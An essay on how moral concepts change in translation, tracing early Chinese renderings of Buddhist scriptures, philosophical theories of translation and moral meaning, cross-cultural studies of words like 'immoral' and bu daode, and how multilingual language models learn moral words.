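# Moral Concepts in Translation: Buddhist History and the Values of Multilingual Language Models

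## Moral words, translation and language models

Languages divide up good and bad conduct in different ways, so translators of moral texts often have to use near equivalents for the central words. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn moral words from text in many languages, some of it translated and some translated from a translation. This raises the questions of whether a moral word keeps its meaning in translation and whether a model that has learned such words gives the same judgment of a case in every language it can write.

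The spread of Buddhism offers an early example of a moral term changing in translation. In the late second century CE, the monk Lokakṣema translated an Indian scripture, the *Aṣṭasāhasrikā Prajñāpāramitā* ("Perfection of Wisdom in Eight Thousand Lines"), into Chinese. In some passages where the Sanskrit text has *gaurava*, meaning respect or reverence, his version has *xiao*, filial piety, the devotion that children owe their parents. Zhi Qian followed this rendering in the third century. According to *The Buddhist Concept of “Filial Piety” in the Context of Early Chinese* (2023), the original sense largely returned only when a later translator, Kumārajīva, made a new translation.

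Chinese readers could hardly have noticed the difference, because practically none of them knew an Indian literary language at this date, as *Gandhari and the early Chinese Buddhist translations reconsidered* points out. They took the translation as the scripture itself. Over time they came to see Buddhism as a religion that also taught filial ethics. One word in one scripture did not bring this about by itself, and some of the other texts they read did teach gratitude to parents in the Indian original. But a reader who met *xiao* in Lokakṣema's version learned a duty that is not in the Sanskrit passage.

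### Thin and thick words

"Filial" is what philosophers call a thick moral term, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. A thin moral term, such as "good" or "wrong," evaluates with little description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* illustrates the contrast with "selfish." A person who calls an act selfish finds some fault with it, but also means that someone put their own interests ahead of other people's, which isn't true of all bad acts. The label "thick" comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued in 1985 that our use of such words depends on the facts and also guides action. If "cruel" fits, for example, somebody often has a reason to stop.

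Much of the descriptive content is specific to particular societies. "Chaste" has a use only within a certain kind of sexual morality. Two societies may understand courage so differently that they have two concepts of it, and a third may have none. The class also has no sharp boundary. It is unclear, for example, whether "honest" is partly evaluative or purely descriptive.

The distinction helps explain why Lokakṣema's choice could pass without notice. Respect and filial piety are both praiseworthy, so a sentence praising respect still expressed praise after the change, although it described something different. A person can revere a teacher or a Buddha without any family tie, whereas *xiao* starts with parents and, for anyone with a Confucian education, implied a set of household duties. This is a substitution, in which the translator renders a source term with an established moral term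 of the target culture that means something different. A thin word such as "wrong" gives a translator less description to get wrong, but it and its usual counterpart in another language may still cover different acts.

### Translations of translations

A single substitution matters more if other translators build on it. A translation chain is a series of translations in which each one after the first starts from the previous translation instead of the original. Translation scholars mostly call this "indirect translation," which *Theoretical, Methodological and Terminological Issues Regarding Indirect Translation* (Rosa, Pięta and Maia 2017) defines as a translation of a translation. Pięta's *Indirect translation* lists many other labels, including "relay," "pivot" and "second-hand" translation. Rosa, Pięta and Maia recommend calling the start of the chain the ultimate source text, the intermediate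 translation the mediating text, and the end the ultimate target text. They borrow an example from Anthony Pym in which Baudelaire translated Poe into French and several poets then translated Baudelaire's French into Spanish, so Spanish readers got Baudelaire's decisions along with Poe's.

Back-translation means translating a translation back into its original language, usually to check it. Suppose a translator renders the English "respect" as *xiao*, and a second translator, who has not seen the English, translates *xiao* back as "filial piety." The mismatch reveals the error. But if the second translator guesses the intended meaning from context and writes "respect," the error goes undetected and Chinese readers still see *xiao*.

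Retranslation is a new translation made from the source text to replace an older one. Not every later version qualifies. Karashima (2013), in *A Study Of the Language Of Early Chinese Buddhist Translations*, counts seven Chinese translations of the scripture that Lokakṣema first put into Chinese in 179. In Karashima's view Zhi Qian seems merely to have given Lokakṣema's wording a more classical Chinese form, and Zhu Fonian, in 382, copied it and replaced the old-fashioned expressions. On that reading both men revised a Chinese text, and a mistake about the Sanskrit could survive their work untouched. Kumārajīva's version of 408 is the clearer case of a retranslation. (Some older scholarship on Chinese literature uses "retranslation" for indirect translation, a usage that has nearly died out.)

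Buddhist texts went through all of these processes over a very long period. *The Spread of Buddhism as Globalization of Knowledge* (Braarvig, 2012) places the religion's beginnings in northern India in the fourth century BCE. Its scriptures circulated in several related Indic languages, including Pali, Gandhari and Sanskrit. Sri Lanka, Burma and Thailand kept their canon in Pali, while the northern branches translated theirs.

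Buddhist monks first visited the Chinese court in the first century CE, and translation into Chinese increased from the late second. The earliest translators had no settled vocabulary for Buddhist ideas and used existing classical Chinese terms. Around 300, Dharmarakṣa did much to create a more suitable terminology. Kumārajīva continued this work, as did Xuanzang, who traveled to India in the seventh century to collect manuscripts. Translators still had few dictionaries or word lists, and the wording of influential translations served as the standard. Readers in Korea, Japan and Vietnam adopted the Chinese texts and for centuries read them in Chinese characters.

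Tibet began translating later, in the seventh century, and took a different approach. The work was rather haphazard at first. *The Tibetan Translations* describes how, at the start of the ninth century, a group of Indian and Tibetan scholars drew up guidelines and a terminology on the king's instructions, which were to bind all future translators, and revised existing translations to match. The work faltered when the Tibetan empire collapsed after 842 and resumed in the late tenth century. Most Tibetan versions were translated directly from Indic originals, but a few were translated from Chinese and are therefore translations of translations.

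For the Mongols, that second position was the normal one. Braarvig compares the place of Tibetan among them to that of Sanskrit among the Tibetans, as the sacred language from which they translated. The Mongols began translating under the Yuan dynasty, which ruled China until 1368. According to Tsadra Foundation's *Influence and Reception of Śāntideva's Works in China and Central Asia*, the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, the Indian author Śāntideva's guide to the Buddhist path, reached Mongolia through Tibetan influence, and Čosgi Odser translated it in 1305. The oldest surviving Mongolian canon dates from 1628–1629, when a committee under Ligdan Khan assembled 883 works. CSMC's *A Multi-volume Manuscript of the Mongolian Buddhist Canon* attributes this speed to the committee's heavy use of earlier translations. Alekseev, Turanskaya and Yampolskaya (2016), in *Mongolian Golden Kanjur Fragments in the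 Collection of the IOM, RAS*, add that the committee altered the notes at the end of those older works to credit its own patron. A printed edition followed in Beijing in 1718–1720.

It is hard to say how often anyone along these chains checked the source. Mongolian translators compared doubtful Tibetan passages with the Sanskrit, according to Study Buddhism's *Historical Lessons for Translating Buddhism*. But Braarvig writes that knowledge of the original languages soon disappeared from East and Central Asia after Buddhism died out in India in the eleventh and twelfth centuries. Perhaps a few specialists could still read those languages while most monks could not.

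Buddhist texts have been translated into modern European languages for nearly two centuries, according to a 2024 lecture published by the Buddhist magazine Tricycle. Some of these translations add another step because they are made from other translations. Study Buddhism, a teaching website, considers it acceptable to make most Polish or Estonian versions from English, provided that the English is accurate. A much older example shows how much a text can change along the way. According to Braarvig, the life story of the Buddha passed through Manichaean and Arabic versions into Latin in 1047 and ended up in Norse as a pious legend about the Christian martyrs Barlaam and Josaphat.

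Braarvig leaves open whether a concept keeps its content when it moves into a completely different culture, and regards this as a basic problem of all translation. In the same lecture, Braarvig notes that the Tibetan verb for "translate" literally means "change."

### How a language model learns a moral word

Language models now learn from this material too. Their training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. It receives a passage up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The procedure repeats this an enormous number of times on books, websites, forums, computer code and other text.

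A language model learns the meaning of "cruel" far more from the word's use than from dictionary definitions in its training text. "Cruel" appears near mentions of victims, pain and taunting, and near expressions of anger and reproach. To predict such passages well, the model has to learn both what kinds of acts people call cruel and that the word condemns them. It therefore learns both the descriptive and the evaluative parts of a thick term from the surrounding words. The same is true of *xiao*, which in most Chinese text appears near mentions of parents, old age, funerals and gratitude. Passages like Lokakṣema's, in which the object of *xiao* is the Buddha or his teaching, affect what the model learns roughly in proportion to how much such text there is, and one ancient scripture provides very little.

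Post-training is further training that shapes how the model behaves. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or have people or other models compare its answers and reward the preferred ones. A model that has only been pretrained can continue a sermon, a court judgment or an online argument equally well. Post-training gives it a default way of answering, which includes how readily it passes judgment when a user describes a quarrel with a sister.

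A single model can answer in many languages because developers train one set of parameters on text in all of them. Much of what the model learns from one language helps it predict text in another, since names and numbers recur, news reports describe the same events, and some documents appear next to their translations. Words used in similar contexts, like "honest" and the French *honnête*, tend to get similar internal representations, which lets the model use in Swahili what it learned mostly from English. This can also make the model represent two words as more similar than their speakers would consider them. Post-training carries over between languages too, though unevenly, and developers usually have far more post-training data in English than in Swahili.

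The comparison with Lokakṣema's readers is limited because they had only one Chinese version and no way to check it against the original. A model's training data may include that version, Kumārajīva's, the Sanskrit, an English translation and a scholarly article on the mistranslation. Even so, the model may not draw on the article when someone asks an ordinary question in Chinese about what they owe their teacher.

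### A word, a verdict, a degree of blame

People who say that morality "changes in translation" can mean quite different things by it. The examples below are invented.

One possibility is that a word changes its meaning in translation. For example, a novelist praises a woman as "loyal" because she told her friend an unwelcome truth, but the translator picks a word that means standing by one's own people whatever they have done. Readers of the translation conclude that the author admires people who cover up for their friends. This happens without anyone asking a model a question or judging a case.

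Another is that the model's verdict changes even though the translation preserves the meaning. For example, a tenant notices that her landlord has forgotten to charge her for a month and keeps quiet about it. A user asks a model in English whether the tenant acted wrongly, and it answers no. A second user puts the same case to the same model in Polish, in a translation that no bilingual reader would fault, and it answers yes.

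The third is that the verdict stays the same but is expressed more harshly or mildly. For example, a driver scratches a parked car and leaves without a note. In one language the model calls this wrong and a bit thoughtless, and suggests an apology. In the other it calls this wrong and adds that the driver is dishonest and should be ashamed. A test that recorded only "wrong" or "not wrong" would miss the difference.

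Such a test can also err in the opposite direction, by registering a change when the model's moral priorities are the same. Suppose a model gives every case a blame score from 0 to 10 and answers "wrong" whenever the score is above 5. In a second language, it adds one point to every score. A case at 2 remains acceptable and a case at 8 remains wrong, but a case at 4.5 rises to 5.5 and becomes wrong. The model ranks its moral priorities in the same order in both languages and is only stricter in the second. This is calibration drift, whereas value drift is a change in which moral considerations the model ranks highest, for instance if it puts fairness above loyalty in one language and does the reverse in the other. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) make this distinction in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, where they compare a model's judgments in English and Chinese.

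A difference in wording between translations can also be mistaken for a difference in the model's moral verdicts. If the tenant's story had called her "discreet" in English and the Polish translation had used a word closer to "sly," the model would have received two different stories, and both answers could be reasonable.

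## What it takes for a moral word to keep its meaning

When Lokakṣema wrote *xiao* where the Sanskrit has "respect," he kept the praise but not the description. A moral word can keep one part of its meaning in translation and lose another, so it helps to compare the parts separately. Four comparisons cover most of what can go wrong: whether the word and its translation apply to the same cases, support the same inferences, rank the same among other values, and guide action in the same way.

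A herding society might have a word for people who take in strangers, which a translator renders as "hospitable." The two words apply to much the same people, so a reader who checks only cases will find little to correct. But among the herders a host must protect a guest, so they can infer that a hospitable man will hide a guest from pursuers, while an English reader infers that he will serve a good dinner. The herders also rank this duty above loyalty to their cousins, while most English speakers would rank hospitality near good manners. A herder who turns a stranger away loses his standing, so herders will get out of bed at night to take one in, whereas an inhospitable Londoner only has fewer visitors. "Dutiful" would better match the word's rank and its effect on action, but it also applies to soldiers and taxpayers.

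The cases a word is applied to are the easiest of the four to check but the hardest to interpret. When two English speakers argue about whether eating meat is wrong, they apply "wrong" to different acts, but we normally assume they mean the same thing by it. If a Chinese speaker and an English speaker differ in the same way, they may disagree about morals, or the dictionary may have paired two words that mean different things. Several philosophers have tried to explain how to tell which.

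### Translation and belief

W. V. Quine doubted that the evidence could ever settle such a question. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist among people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai." The linguist writes down "rabbit," but "undetached part of a rabbit" would fit the same occasions. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one helps only if the linguist already knows the local word for "same." The linguist can make either translation fit the answers by changing the guess about that word.

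Quine argues from three premises that there is no fact about which translation manual is right. The first is that translators have no evidence except what speakers say and do in observable circumstances. The second is that several complete manuals could fit all of that evidence and still contradict one another. The third is that meaning contains nothing beyond what such evidence could reveal.

Noam Chomsky replied that data never single out one theory in any science, so linguistics has no special problem. Quine answered that even a complete physics would not determine which translation manual to choose. In 1975, Gareth Evans made a narrower objection that is more useful to a translator. If "gavagai" meant a part of a rabbit, speakers should accept "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with a white foot. If they refuse, they are probably talking about whole rabbits. Evans's point supports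 comparing inferences as well as cases, because how a word combines with others can rule out translations that fit the word alone.

Moral words are harder to translate than words like "rabbit", because agreement about what is cruel already depends on beliefs about pain and intention. Quine draws no sharp line between a difference in meaning and a disagreement. If speakers of another language seem to call theft good, a linguist can attribute a strange belief to them or revise the translation. Quine advises suspecting the translation when it makes people seem to say something absurd.

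Donald Davidson turned this advice into a condition on understanding anyone. An interpreter can observe which sentences a speaker accepts and when. But acceptance depends on both what the sentence means and what the speaker believes, and at the start the interpreter knows neither. Davidson argued in papers of the 1970s that the interpreter must therefore assume that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards, and work out the meanings from there. This is the principle of charity, and it implies that a translation is bad if it makes a people wrong about nearly everything. People can still disagree, but only if they agree about much else. Two peoples can disagree about euthanasia, for example, if they mostly agree about what counts as killing, suffering and consent.

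The principle of charity supports comparing cases and, because it requires consistency, comparing inferences. But a translator who applied it strictly to a slave-owning society might turn that society's defense of slavery into something the translator could agree with. In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed instead attributing to people the beliefs one could understand them having in their position, including mistaken ones. That seems the better rule for moral texts, since a translator can understand why a Roman defended slavery without agreeing with him.

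### Praise for different things

R. M. Hare thought that a word in another language could mean "good" even if its speakers applied it to very different people than we do. In his example from *The Language of Morals* (1952), a missionary lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book that lists a local word for "good." The missionary applies "good" to the meek and gentle, but the islanders apply their word to bold, burly people who have collected more scalps than average.

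Hare argues that the translation is correct because both words commend and thereby guide choices. The missionary and the islanders each use their word as their most general term of commendation, but they commend different people. They plainly disagree, yet if each word only described the sort of person its users admire, both sides could be right and would have nothing to argue about. On this view, the words would differ in meaning if the islanders' word turned out not to commend at all, for example if it meant only "fierce" and they also said it of enemies and wild pigs.

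Philippa Foot objected that people cannot commend just anything. If a tribe's supposed word for "good" applied to clasping one's hands three times an hour, and nobody could connect this with any human benefit or harm, we would doubt that the word meant "good." So even a thin word must share some cases with the word used to translate it. Hare's islanders pass this test because we can easily see why a people at war would admire courage.

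In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons constructed a similar case to argue against Richard Boyd's theory of moral language. Boyd had proposed that a moral word refers to whatever property causally regulates its use over time, much as "water" refers to H2O because that is what people have been drinking and washing in. Hilary Putnam had already imagined a Twin Earth where the lakes contain another chemical, XYZ. If an Earthling and someone from Twin Earth argued over whether a glass contains "water", they would merely be using the same word for two different substances.

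Earth and Moral Twin Earth differ in what regulates the word "good." On Earth it is the maximization of happiness, and on Moral Twin Earth it is the maximization of happiness within absolute prohibitions, such as one on breaking promises. People on both planets otherwise use "good" alike when they deliberate and criticize each other. When breaking a promise would increase happiness, an Earthling calls it good and a Twin says it is not. McPherson's *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism* sets out the argument that this case raises against Boyd's theory. On that theory, the two words refer to different properties, so if moral concepts refer to the same thing in every context, the two speakers have different concepts. But they seem to disagree in substance, and Horgan and Timmons assume that substantive disagreement requires a shared concept. They conclude that the theory makes the wrong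 prediction and should be rejected.

If the argument works, it favors the comparison of action, because the shared role in deliberation and criticism produces the impression of a real disagreement. Philosophers have attacked nearly every step. Merli, in *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), argues that the story leaves out too much and that a fuller version loses its force. Suppose the people on both planets had finished their moral inquiries, and each side had answers it considered decisive to everything the other could say. According to Merli, we might then doubt that they were discussing the same subject. McPherson is not convinced, because the two sides would presumably also disagree about what counts as a finished inquiry, and one can build a new Twin Earth case on that phrase. Jorn Sonderholm has questioned whether our intuitions about such cases are reliable, and Horgan and Timmons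 defend them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

Another group of replies matters more for translation. In *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, Geirsson accepts that the Earthling and the Twin really disagree but denies that their words must therefore have the same reference. David Copp and Merli suggest that they disagree about what to do, which is possible even if they use different concepts. If this is right, the missionary's quarrel with the cannibals shows only that both sides want to influence the same choices, not that the grammar book was correct. Similarly, if my neighbor calls my hedge "untidy" and I call it "natural," we can quarrel even though the words aren't synonyms.

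### Words tied to a way of life

Neither the island nor Moral Twin Earth involves a thick word. Hare held that one could in principle separate the description in such a word from the evaluation. An outsider could then learn the descriptive part of "cruel" and predict its use in new cases without knowing why people care about cruelty. Williams, drawing on John McDowell, doubted this because speakers extend a thick word to new cases in light of the concern behind it. An observer who does not grasp that concern will sooner or later guess wrong. The observer need not share the concern, just as an anthropologist can understand a taboo without keeping it.

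For thick words, then, applying the word correctly depends on understanding how it guides action. Williams also distinguishes disputes over how a word applies from rejection of the word itself. People who share the word "chaste" can disagree about whether a particular widow was chaste. A reader who has no use for the word rejects the outlook that gives the word its point, and so takes neither side. Simon Blackburn objected that the attitude a thick word expresses is less fixed than Williams supposed, because speakers can change it with their tone of voice. Two people can call an uncle frugal for reusing tea bags, one in admiration and the other with a sneer. Blackburn's objection seems right about some words, but it is difficult to say "cruel" in an admiring tone and keep the ordinary meaning.

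Alasdair MacIntyre went further in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), arguing that some words lose their meaning when translated between traditions. The Irish name *Doire Columcille* and the English name *Londonderry* refer to the same place, but the first recalls Saint Columba's oak grove and the second a settlement from London, and each suggests whose place it is. MacIntyre thinks that words such as "justice" also get their sense from a tradition's texts, institutions and past arguments. Speakers of modern international languages share few of these. A translator into such a language can use a familiar word and lose the connections, or explain them, which teaches readers what other people believed but doesn't give them a word they could use themselves. Only someone who has learned both languages as their own speakers do can see what is missing and distinguish differences in wording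 from moral disagreements.

MacIntyre's argument mainly supports comparing inferences and rank, since those are what a word gets from its tradition. Davidson had already replied in 1974 that people who call a language untranslatable usually go on to explain in English what its sentences mean. That is a fair point about whole languages, but it is less useful to a translator, who can't replace one word with three pages of explanation.

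### What people call "immoral"

"Immoral" seems easy to translate because it describes so little. The usual Chinese counterpart is *bu daode*. Before using it in *Immorality East and West* (2015), Buchtel, Guan and colleagues consulted dictionaries and official usage and surveyed 47 bilingual students in Hong Kong. Of the 16 asked to translate "immoral," 15 wrote *bu daode*. The other 31 were given a choice between *bu daode* and a word closer to "evil," and all chose *bu daode*.

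The researchers then asked 609 students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing to complete a sentence beginning "That person is really immoral." Killing was among the ten most common examples in Vancouver and Melbourne, but the Chinese students almost never mentioned it. Students in Shanghai most often wrote about littering and spitting in the street. In a second study, 480 students saw 26 kinds of behavior and classified each as immoral, as wrong though "immoral" was not the best word, or as not wrong at all. These are the percentages who chose "immoral" for some of them:

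| Behavior | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a person | 81 | 75 | 42 |
| Stealing | 83 | 72 | 56 |
| Cheating on a spouse | 83 | 92 | 79 |
| Disrespect to parents | 30 | 59 | 74 |
| Littering | 20 | 35 | 67 |
| Spitting in the street | 11 | 42 | 70 |
| Talking and laughing loudly in public | 2 | 14 | 60 |

The 58% of Beijing students who did not call killing immoral all still called it wrong, and Buchtel and colleagues suggest that they may have seen it as a matter for the law. The gap on killing is therefore mostly about the word "immoral". On loud talking, the groups disagree about the conduct itself, since most Beijing students called it immoral, while the most common answer in Canada and Australia was that it is not wrong at all. Without the option to call an act wrong but not immoral, the survey would have mixed up these two kinds of difference.

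A third study, with 128 Americans and 315 mainland Chinese, examined what the word implies. Participants judged whether each behavior was immoral and rated how harmful and how uncivilized it was. The two countries largely agreed about harm, with a correlation of 0.80 between their average ratings. Among Americans, the share calling a behavior immoral correlated strongly with its harmfulness (0.92). Among the Chinese, that share correlated strongly with incivility (0.83) and only weakly with harm (0.27). So an American who hears that someone did something immoral can infer that somebody probably got hurt, but a Chinese listener who hears *bu daode* has much less reason to infer this.

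The Hong Kong results are hard to explain by language alone. Students there answered in Chinese and saw the same Chinese word as the students in Beijing, yet their answers fell between those of Beijing and the Western countries. Buchtel and colleagues attribute this to the city's mixed heritage. A dictionary translation may therefore be more accurate for one community of speakers than for another.

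In *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018) asked about 350 people in the United States, mainland China and Lithuania to list at least five behaviors. Some participants listed immoral behaviors (*bu daode* in Chinese) and others listed uncultured ones (*bu wenming*). Among those who listed immoral behaviors, 82% of the 60 Americans mentioned killing, as did 38% of the 61 Lithuanians but only one of the 57 Chinese participants. Twelve of the 20 most common *bu daode* behaviors were also among the 20 most common *bu wenming* behaviors, compared with an overlap of two in the American lists and five in the Lithuanian lists. "That's rude, but it isn't immoral" makes an obvious point in English, but its usual Chinese translation draws a much weaker contrast.

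The same researchers looked for a better Chinese equivalent of "immoral." *Bu lunli*, often translated "unethical," brought to mind wrongs against specific people, frequently relatives, and its top ten examples shared only stealing and adultery with the American list for "immoral." *Bu hefa*, "illegal," shared killing, stealing, cheating and rape with that list. Judged by typical cases alone, *bu hefa* is the closest of the three Chinese terms to "immoral," though no one would translate "immoral" as "illegal."

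According to *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"* (Berniūnas, 2019), the Mongolian term *yos surtakhuun* was coined at the start of the Soviet era to translate the European idea of morality, which had arrived through Russian. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) The term combines *yos*, the proper way of doing things, with a word for what one has been taught. Berniūnas asked 95 Mongolians, mostly students, for examples. Of the 49 who listed behavior contrary to *yos surtakhuun*, 16 mentioned disrespect, eight lying, and two killing. The lists were short, about three items each, perhaps because the task came at the end of a longer questionnaire. Still, after a century of official equivalence, the typical examples of *yos surtakhuun* differed from those of the European concept.

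Such lists record what comes to mind first, not everything a word covers. Hardly any Chinese participants volunteered killing, but 42% in Beijing called it *bu daode* when they saw it on a list they were given. Volunteered answers also don't measure how seriously people take harm. Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2019) found that Chinese participants condemned harmful and unfair actions with strong conviction. *Are there different moral domains?* (Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa) reports that participants in Mongolia treated rules as binding everywhere, regardless of what the authorities permit, in all five areas of morality studied, including harm.

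There is less evidence on rank and action. Buchtel and colleagues say it would be strange if a murderer suffered less social exclusion than someone who spits in the street, but they did not test this. They cite a survey by Linda Skitka and others that used the same Chinese word for "moral". It found that moral conviction predicted support for excluding people about as strongly in China as in the United States. On that evidence, *daode* guides action much as "moral" does, so Hare would probably have accepted the translation. MacIntyre would not have, because the typical cases and the inferences differ.

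### Kuśala: good, wholesome or skilful?

The Sanskrit *kuśala*, in Pali *kusala*, is a harder test. Harvey (2011) describes it and its opposite, *akusala*, as perhaps the most common terms in early Buddhist texts for praiseworthy and reprehensible actions or states of mind. Chinese translators generally used *shan*, the ordinary word for "good." English translators have used "good," "wholesome" and "skilful."

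In 1992, Damien Keown argued for translating *kusala* as "good" rather than "skilful." He pointed out that "good" and *kusala* can both praise a person's character or technique, while "skilful" praises only technique, so English speakers don't talk about a boy scout's "skilful deed for the day." Keown also thought that "skilful" made Buddhist ethics look utilitarian, as if actions mattered only for their results. Cousins replied in *Good or Skilful?* (1996) that people value skill for other reasons too. If "skilful" sounds odd in English, that may simply reflect an idea that English speakers do not have.

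Cousins found that the Pali canon uses *kusala* more than thirty times for proficiency in an art or craft, such as playing the harp, cooking or tracking elephants. It means "expert," "clever" or "wise" about twice as often. It describes mental states in a very large number of other passages, and Cousins argues that most of these are mainly about meditation. The translation "good states" makes an English reader think first of kindness and honesty. "Skilful" suits the harpist and, with some explanation, the meditator, but sounds wrong for a gift to a beggar. "Wholesome" suits the gift and the state of mind but not the elephant tracker. *Shan* works fairly well because in classical Chinese it can also mean being good at something, as in *shan zhan*, "good at fighting."

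The inferences are harder to preserve. Cousins takes the original sense of *kusala* to be "intelligent," and the early Buddhist sense to be "produced by wisdom." The word that most often appears beside it is "blameless," and in the texts, what is *kusala* should also have pleasant results. "Skilful" keeps the connection with intelligence but loses the blamelessness, since a burglar can be skilful. "Good" keeps the blamelessness but loses the connection with intelligence. "Wholesome" suggests health, which is one of the five senses that the commentator Buddhaghosa lists, although Cousins regards it as general Indian usage with no special Buddhist meaning. According to *The Buddhist Concept of "Filial Piety"*, whether an act is *kuśala* depends on its motive, the happiness or suffering it directly causes, and whether it helps a person toward nirvana. A newcomer would not infer the last of these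 from "good" or *shan*.

The most important word for judging the rank of *kusala* is *puñña*, usually translated "merit." *Classes Of Moral Agent And The Art Of Persuasion* (Adam 2006) treats the two words as distinct but related vocabularies of good action. Cousins finds *puñña* mainly in connection with giving and other parts of lay life. Monks tempted to leave the order even reason that a layman can enjoy himself and still do *puñña*, deeds that bring good fortune. The Buddha's path itself is almost always described in terms of *kusala*. Translating both words as "good deeds" hides the fact that *kusala* ranks higher. The standard Pali dictionary, in an entry reproduced on the website Buddhadust, equates the moral sense of *kusala* with *puñña*, but Cousins thinks that later commentaries misled its editors. *Kusala* also outranks family duty. In one discourse, a man in hell pleads that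 he did evil for his parents' sake, but the plea does not help him.

The effect of translation on action is clearest with the negative term. F. L. Woodward translates the Buddha's instruction as "Abandon evil, monks," while Thanissaro Bhikkhu uses "unskillful." Both versions are instructions to stop, but "evil" suggests guilt and perhaps punishment. Cousins agrees with the anthropologist Martin Southwold that Buddhism lacks the strong sense of moral evil found in some monotheistic religions. "Unskillful" suggests a mistake that one can learn to avoid. This is closer to the passage, in which the Buddha recommends giving these things up because doing so leads to happiness.

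None of the three English words passes all four comparisons, and the best choice depends partly on the date of the text. Cousins thinks that *kusala* gradually widened in meaning, so that by the time of the commentaries it could often simply mean "good." The commentators held that, strictly, only a state of mind accompanied by knowledge is *kusala*, but that people call other states *kusala* by convention, just as they call a fan a "palm-leaf fan" even when it is made of something else. "Good" is therefore a reasonable translation of the word as the commentators used it, but it is misleading in many of the older discourses they were explaining.

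## How early Chinese translators changed Buddhist moral vocabulary

Early translators into Chinese changed the moral vocabulary of Buddhist scriptures by replacing words, adding words, and changing the order in which people and their duties appear. When Buddhism arrived, Confucianism was already the mainstream ideology and took the family as its model of society, as Hamar notes in *The Buddhist Interpretation of the Confucianist Concept of Family*. Adaptation to Confucian values explains some of the differences between Chinese scriptures and their Indian counterparts, but others probably go back to Indian texts that no longer exist.

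### Respect becomes filial piety

Lokakṣema's use of *xiao* for "respect" was part of a wider pattern. In his and Zhi Qian's translations of the *Perfection of Wisdom in Eight Thousand Lines*, *xiao* and *ci* (kindness or compassion) correspond to at least five Sanskrit words. *The Buddhist Concept of “Filial Piety” in the Context of Early Chinese* lists them, drawing on Karashima's *A Glossary of Lokaksema's Translation of The Astasāhasrikā Prajñāpāramitā* (2010). *Gaurava* and *gauravatā* mean respect or reverence, while *priya* ("dear"), *manāpa* ("pleasing") and *kāma* ("desire" or "love") express affection and pleasure. The words appear in passages about reverence and affection for the Buddha and his teaching.

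Neither Chinese word applies to the same cases as the Sanskrit. *Xiao* implies a family tie that *gaurava* does not. *Priya* describes the thing that someone loves, while *ci* describes the feeling of the person who loves it. In Confucian family ethics, *ci* is typically what parents feel for their children, in return for *xiao*, so a disciple who felt *ci* for the Buddha would be taking the parent's role.

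The inferences change too, since *xiao* implies household duties that *gaurava* does not. *Xiao* also ranks higher as a virtue. In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, which Guang (2016) quotes in *The Teaching and Practice of Filial Piety in Buddhism*, Confucius describes it as the root of all virtue. The translation affects readers' actions least. Someone who reads that he owes the Buddha's teaching filial devotion will still honor it, perhaps more energetically than if he had read "respect."

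Kumārajīva largely restored the Sanskrit sense when he retranslated the scripture. Even a literal version would have contained something related to *xiao* or *ci*, although the same article on early Chinese translation claims otherwise. The twelfth chapter of the Sanskrit text compares the Perfection of Wisdom to a mother whose children look after her when she is ill, because she gave birth to them. Indian monastic rules also encouraged pupils to regard their teacher as a father, according to *中古佛教的師弟之道和孝道觀念*, a study by Shengkai (聖凱, 2021) of filial piety and the ethics of teachers and pupils. Lokakṣema therefore had some encouragement from Indian Buddhism when he turned an occasional comparison into the literal wording.

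A more drastic example comes from the *Nāgasena Bhikṣu Sūtra*, an early Chinese version of a dialogue between a king and the monk Nāgasena. The king asks who the filial are. Nāgasena answers that all good people are filial, and that filial piety is the basis of the thirty-seven *pin*, the practices that lead to awakening. The corresponding passage in the Pali version, the *Questions of Milinda*, instead uses *sīla*, which means moral conduct in general. If the Chinese translator worked from a similar text, he replaced morality as a whole with one family virtue. A reader would think that Buddhists, like Confucians, build everything else on filial piety.

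Pairing two words can change both. Europeans began equating "filial piety" with *xiao* in the seventeenth century, and the English phrase then took on increasingly negative connotations, according to *Consequences of the conflation of xiao and filial piety in English*. Buddhist writers similarly broadened the meaning of *xiao*. The *Brahmajāla Sūtra*, which many scholars think was composed in China, includes an instruction to regard all men as one's fathers and all women as one's mothers, because over countless lives one has been born to each of them. In the fourth century, the scholar Sun Chuo argued that a monk who pursues liberation honors his parents more than a son who stays home to serve them. To readers who had absorbed such ideas, *xiao* toward the Buddha would have seemed less odd than it did in 179.

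### Adding someone to be reborn

Most Indian Buddhists denied that people have a lasting self. They held that deeds still have results, often in a later life, but that nothing permanent passes from the person who acts to the person who experiences the result. In the *Questions of Milinda*, Nāgasena compares this to a lamp that burns all night. The flame before dawn is neither quite the same as the evening flame nor a different one.

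Stories about rebirth are hard to tell in these terms, and Chinese translators did not always try. In *The Characteristics of Chinese Buddhist Translation*, the first chapter of *How Buddhism Acquired a Soul on the Way to China*, Park (2012) argues that the translators' linguistic and cultural circumstances left them free to insert terms for a permanent agent in *saṃsāra*, the cycle of rebirth.

Adding a noun can change what a moral statement implies, even if the translator renders every moral word in it accurately. In an invented example, the Indian text has "Because of this theft, after death there is rebirth in hell," and the translator writes "Because of this theft, after death his *shen* enters hell." *Shen* was an ordinary Chinese word for a spirit, which might outlive the body. A reader of either version learns to avoid theft, but a reader of the Chinese can also infer that the thief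 himself will suffer. On the usual Indian view, that inference needs a good deal of qualification.

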